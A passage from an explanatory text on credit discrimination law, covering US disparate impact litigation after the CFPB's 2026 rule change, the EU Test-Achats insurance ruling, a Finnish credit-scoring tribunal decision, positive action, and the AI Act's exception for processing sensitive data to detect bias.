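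The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It challenges the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs' lawyers point out that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. Neither court had ruled by early December 2026.

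The Act protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. A borrower who lost a loan because of a neutral policy in late 2026 could therefore win the legal argument against the rule and still not receive damages.

### What lenders still have to consider

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans for buying, building or repairing a home. *Inclusive Communities* still binds the lower courts, so a mortgage lender that uses a single cutoff and approves 70 per cent of one racial group and 40 per cent of another may have to justify that cutoff. For a car loan or a credit card, the same gap no longer violates Regulation B unless the lender intended it. The Fair Housing Act also protects fewer traits than the credit law. It covers race, sex and disability, for example, but not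 age or marital status.

Some states allow disparate impact claims over other kinds of credit. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that the company's scoring model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

Federal enforcement had weakened before the CFPB changed its rule. In April 2025, President Trump issued an order against disparate impact that required the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies that enforce the credit law to review their pending cases based on that theory. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue under the remaining laws, and one commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would keep their testing programmes for this reason. That seems likely for large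 mortgage lenders. A company that offers only credit cards, in states without such laws, now has much less reason to look for a less discriminatory model.

### Sex and insurance in Europe

European Union law forbids discrimination by sex, race and ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, including loans. It also forbids indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

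A 2004 EU directive on sex discrimination included an exception that let countries allow insurers to charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

The court did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the directive's own goal was equal premiums for women and men, and that an exception with no end date would let countries postpone that goal forever. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, had argued more broadly that sex was a convenient substitute for things that insurers find harder to measure, such as people's work, diet and smoking, and that convenience did not justify using it.

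The judgment therefore bans insurers from using sex to set prices, even where it would make them more accurate. The cost falls on whichever sex has the lower risk. Careful young women pay more for car insurance, and men, who tend to die younger, get a smaller income for life from the same pension savings. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still let insurers use features that predict risk in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, although men on average drive more powerful cars. This resembles Prince and Schwarcz's test for a proxy, which is whether a feature predicts anything beyond group membership.

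### A credit score in Finland

A Finnish case applied similar principles to a credit score. In 2015 a lender refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments. The lender's scoring system had given him points according to how often people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence defaulted.

Women scored higher than men, and Swedish speakers higher than Finnish speakers. The man, a Finnish speaker from a rural area, would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. The lender had not looked at his income or his own financial position.

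Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided in March 2018 that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. It ordered the lender to stop using the method, under threat of a €100,000 fine. The lender had argued that it was checking creditworthiness, as the law required. The tribunal replied that such a check has to concern the applicant's own circumstances, not the payment records of people who resemble him.

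The lender's score resembles the one that gives everybody their group's base rate, and it is wrong under most of the accounts of wrongful discrimination discussed earlier because it ignores evidence about the applicant. We can therefore infer little from this case about how the tribunal would rule on a detailed individual score that also included sex. An American court would also reject the use of sex, but it would probably accept age in a sound scoring system, and it would probably accept place of residence unless the lender had intended it as a proxy.

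### Positive action

The European directives let countries keep or adopt measures, known as positive action, that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex or ethnic origin. Finland's law, for instance, permits different treatment that is proportionate and aims to promote equality in practice. Whether a bank could lower its cutoff for a disadvantaged group on its own initiative depends largely on national law.

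The Court of Justice has set the limits of positive action mainly in cases about jobs. In *Marschall* (1997) it allowed a German rule that preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented, because an employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to women over better-qualified men.

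By analogy, automatically applying a lower cutoff to everyone in B would be hard to defend. A lender could reply that lending to more people in B, unlike hiring more of them, displaces nobody in A. The court has not had to decide how much this difference matters.

### Sensitive data under the AI Act

European lenders have found it harder than American ones to test for racial bias, because data protection law treats ethnic origin as specially sensitive and generally forbids organisations to process it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for systems that score people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. The companies that build them may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

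Before using sensitive data, the company must establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also limit who can see the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Sex and age are not on the list of specially sensitive data, so a lender can test for gaps between women and men under the ordinary data protection rules.

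An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended the exception to organisations that use a high-risk system built by someone else, such as a bank that buys its scoring model, and to AI systems outside the high-risk class. The same amendment delayed the main duties for high-risk credit scoring systems until 2 December 2027, so lenders may test for bias before the AI Act requires it.

Under the exception, a bank could use ethnic origin to discover that its model underrates borrowers from one ethnic group, and then replace a faulty variable or collect better data, but it could not use ethnic origin to decide on a loan. A separate directive on consumer credit, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, also bars lenders from using specially sensitive data to assess an individual applicant. The bank therefore could not add points for people from that group, even if that were the only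 accurate way to correct the error.
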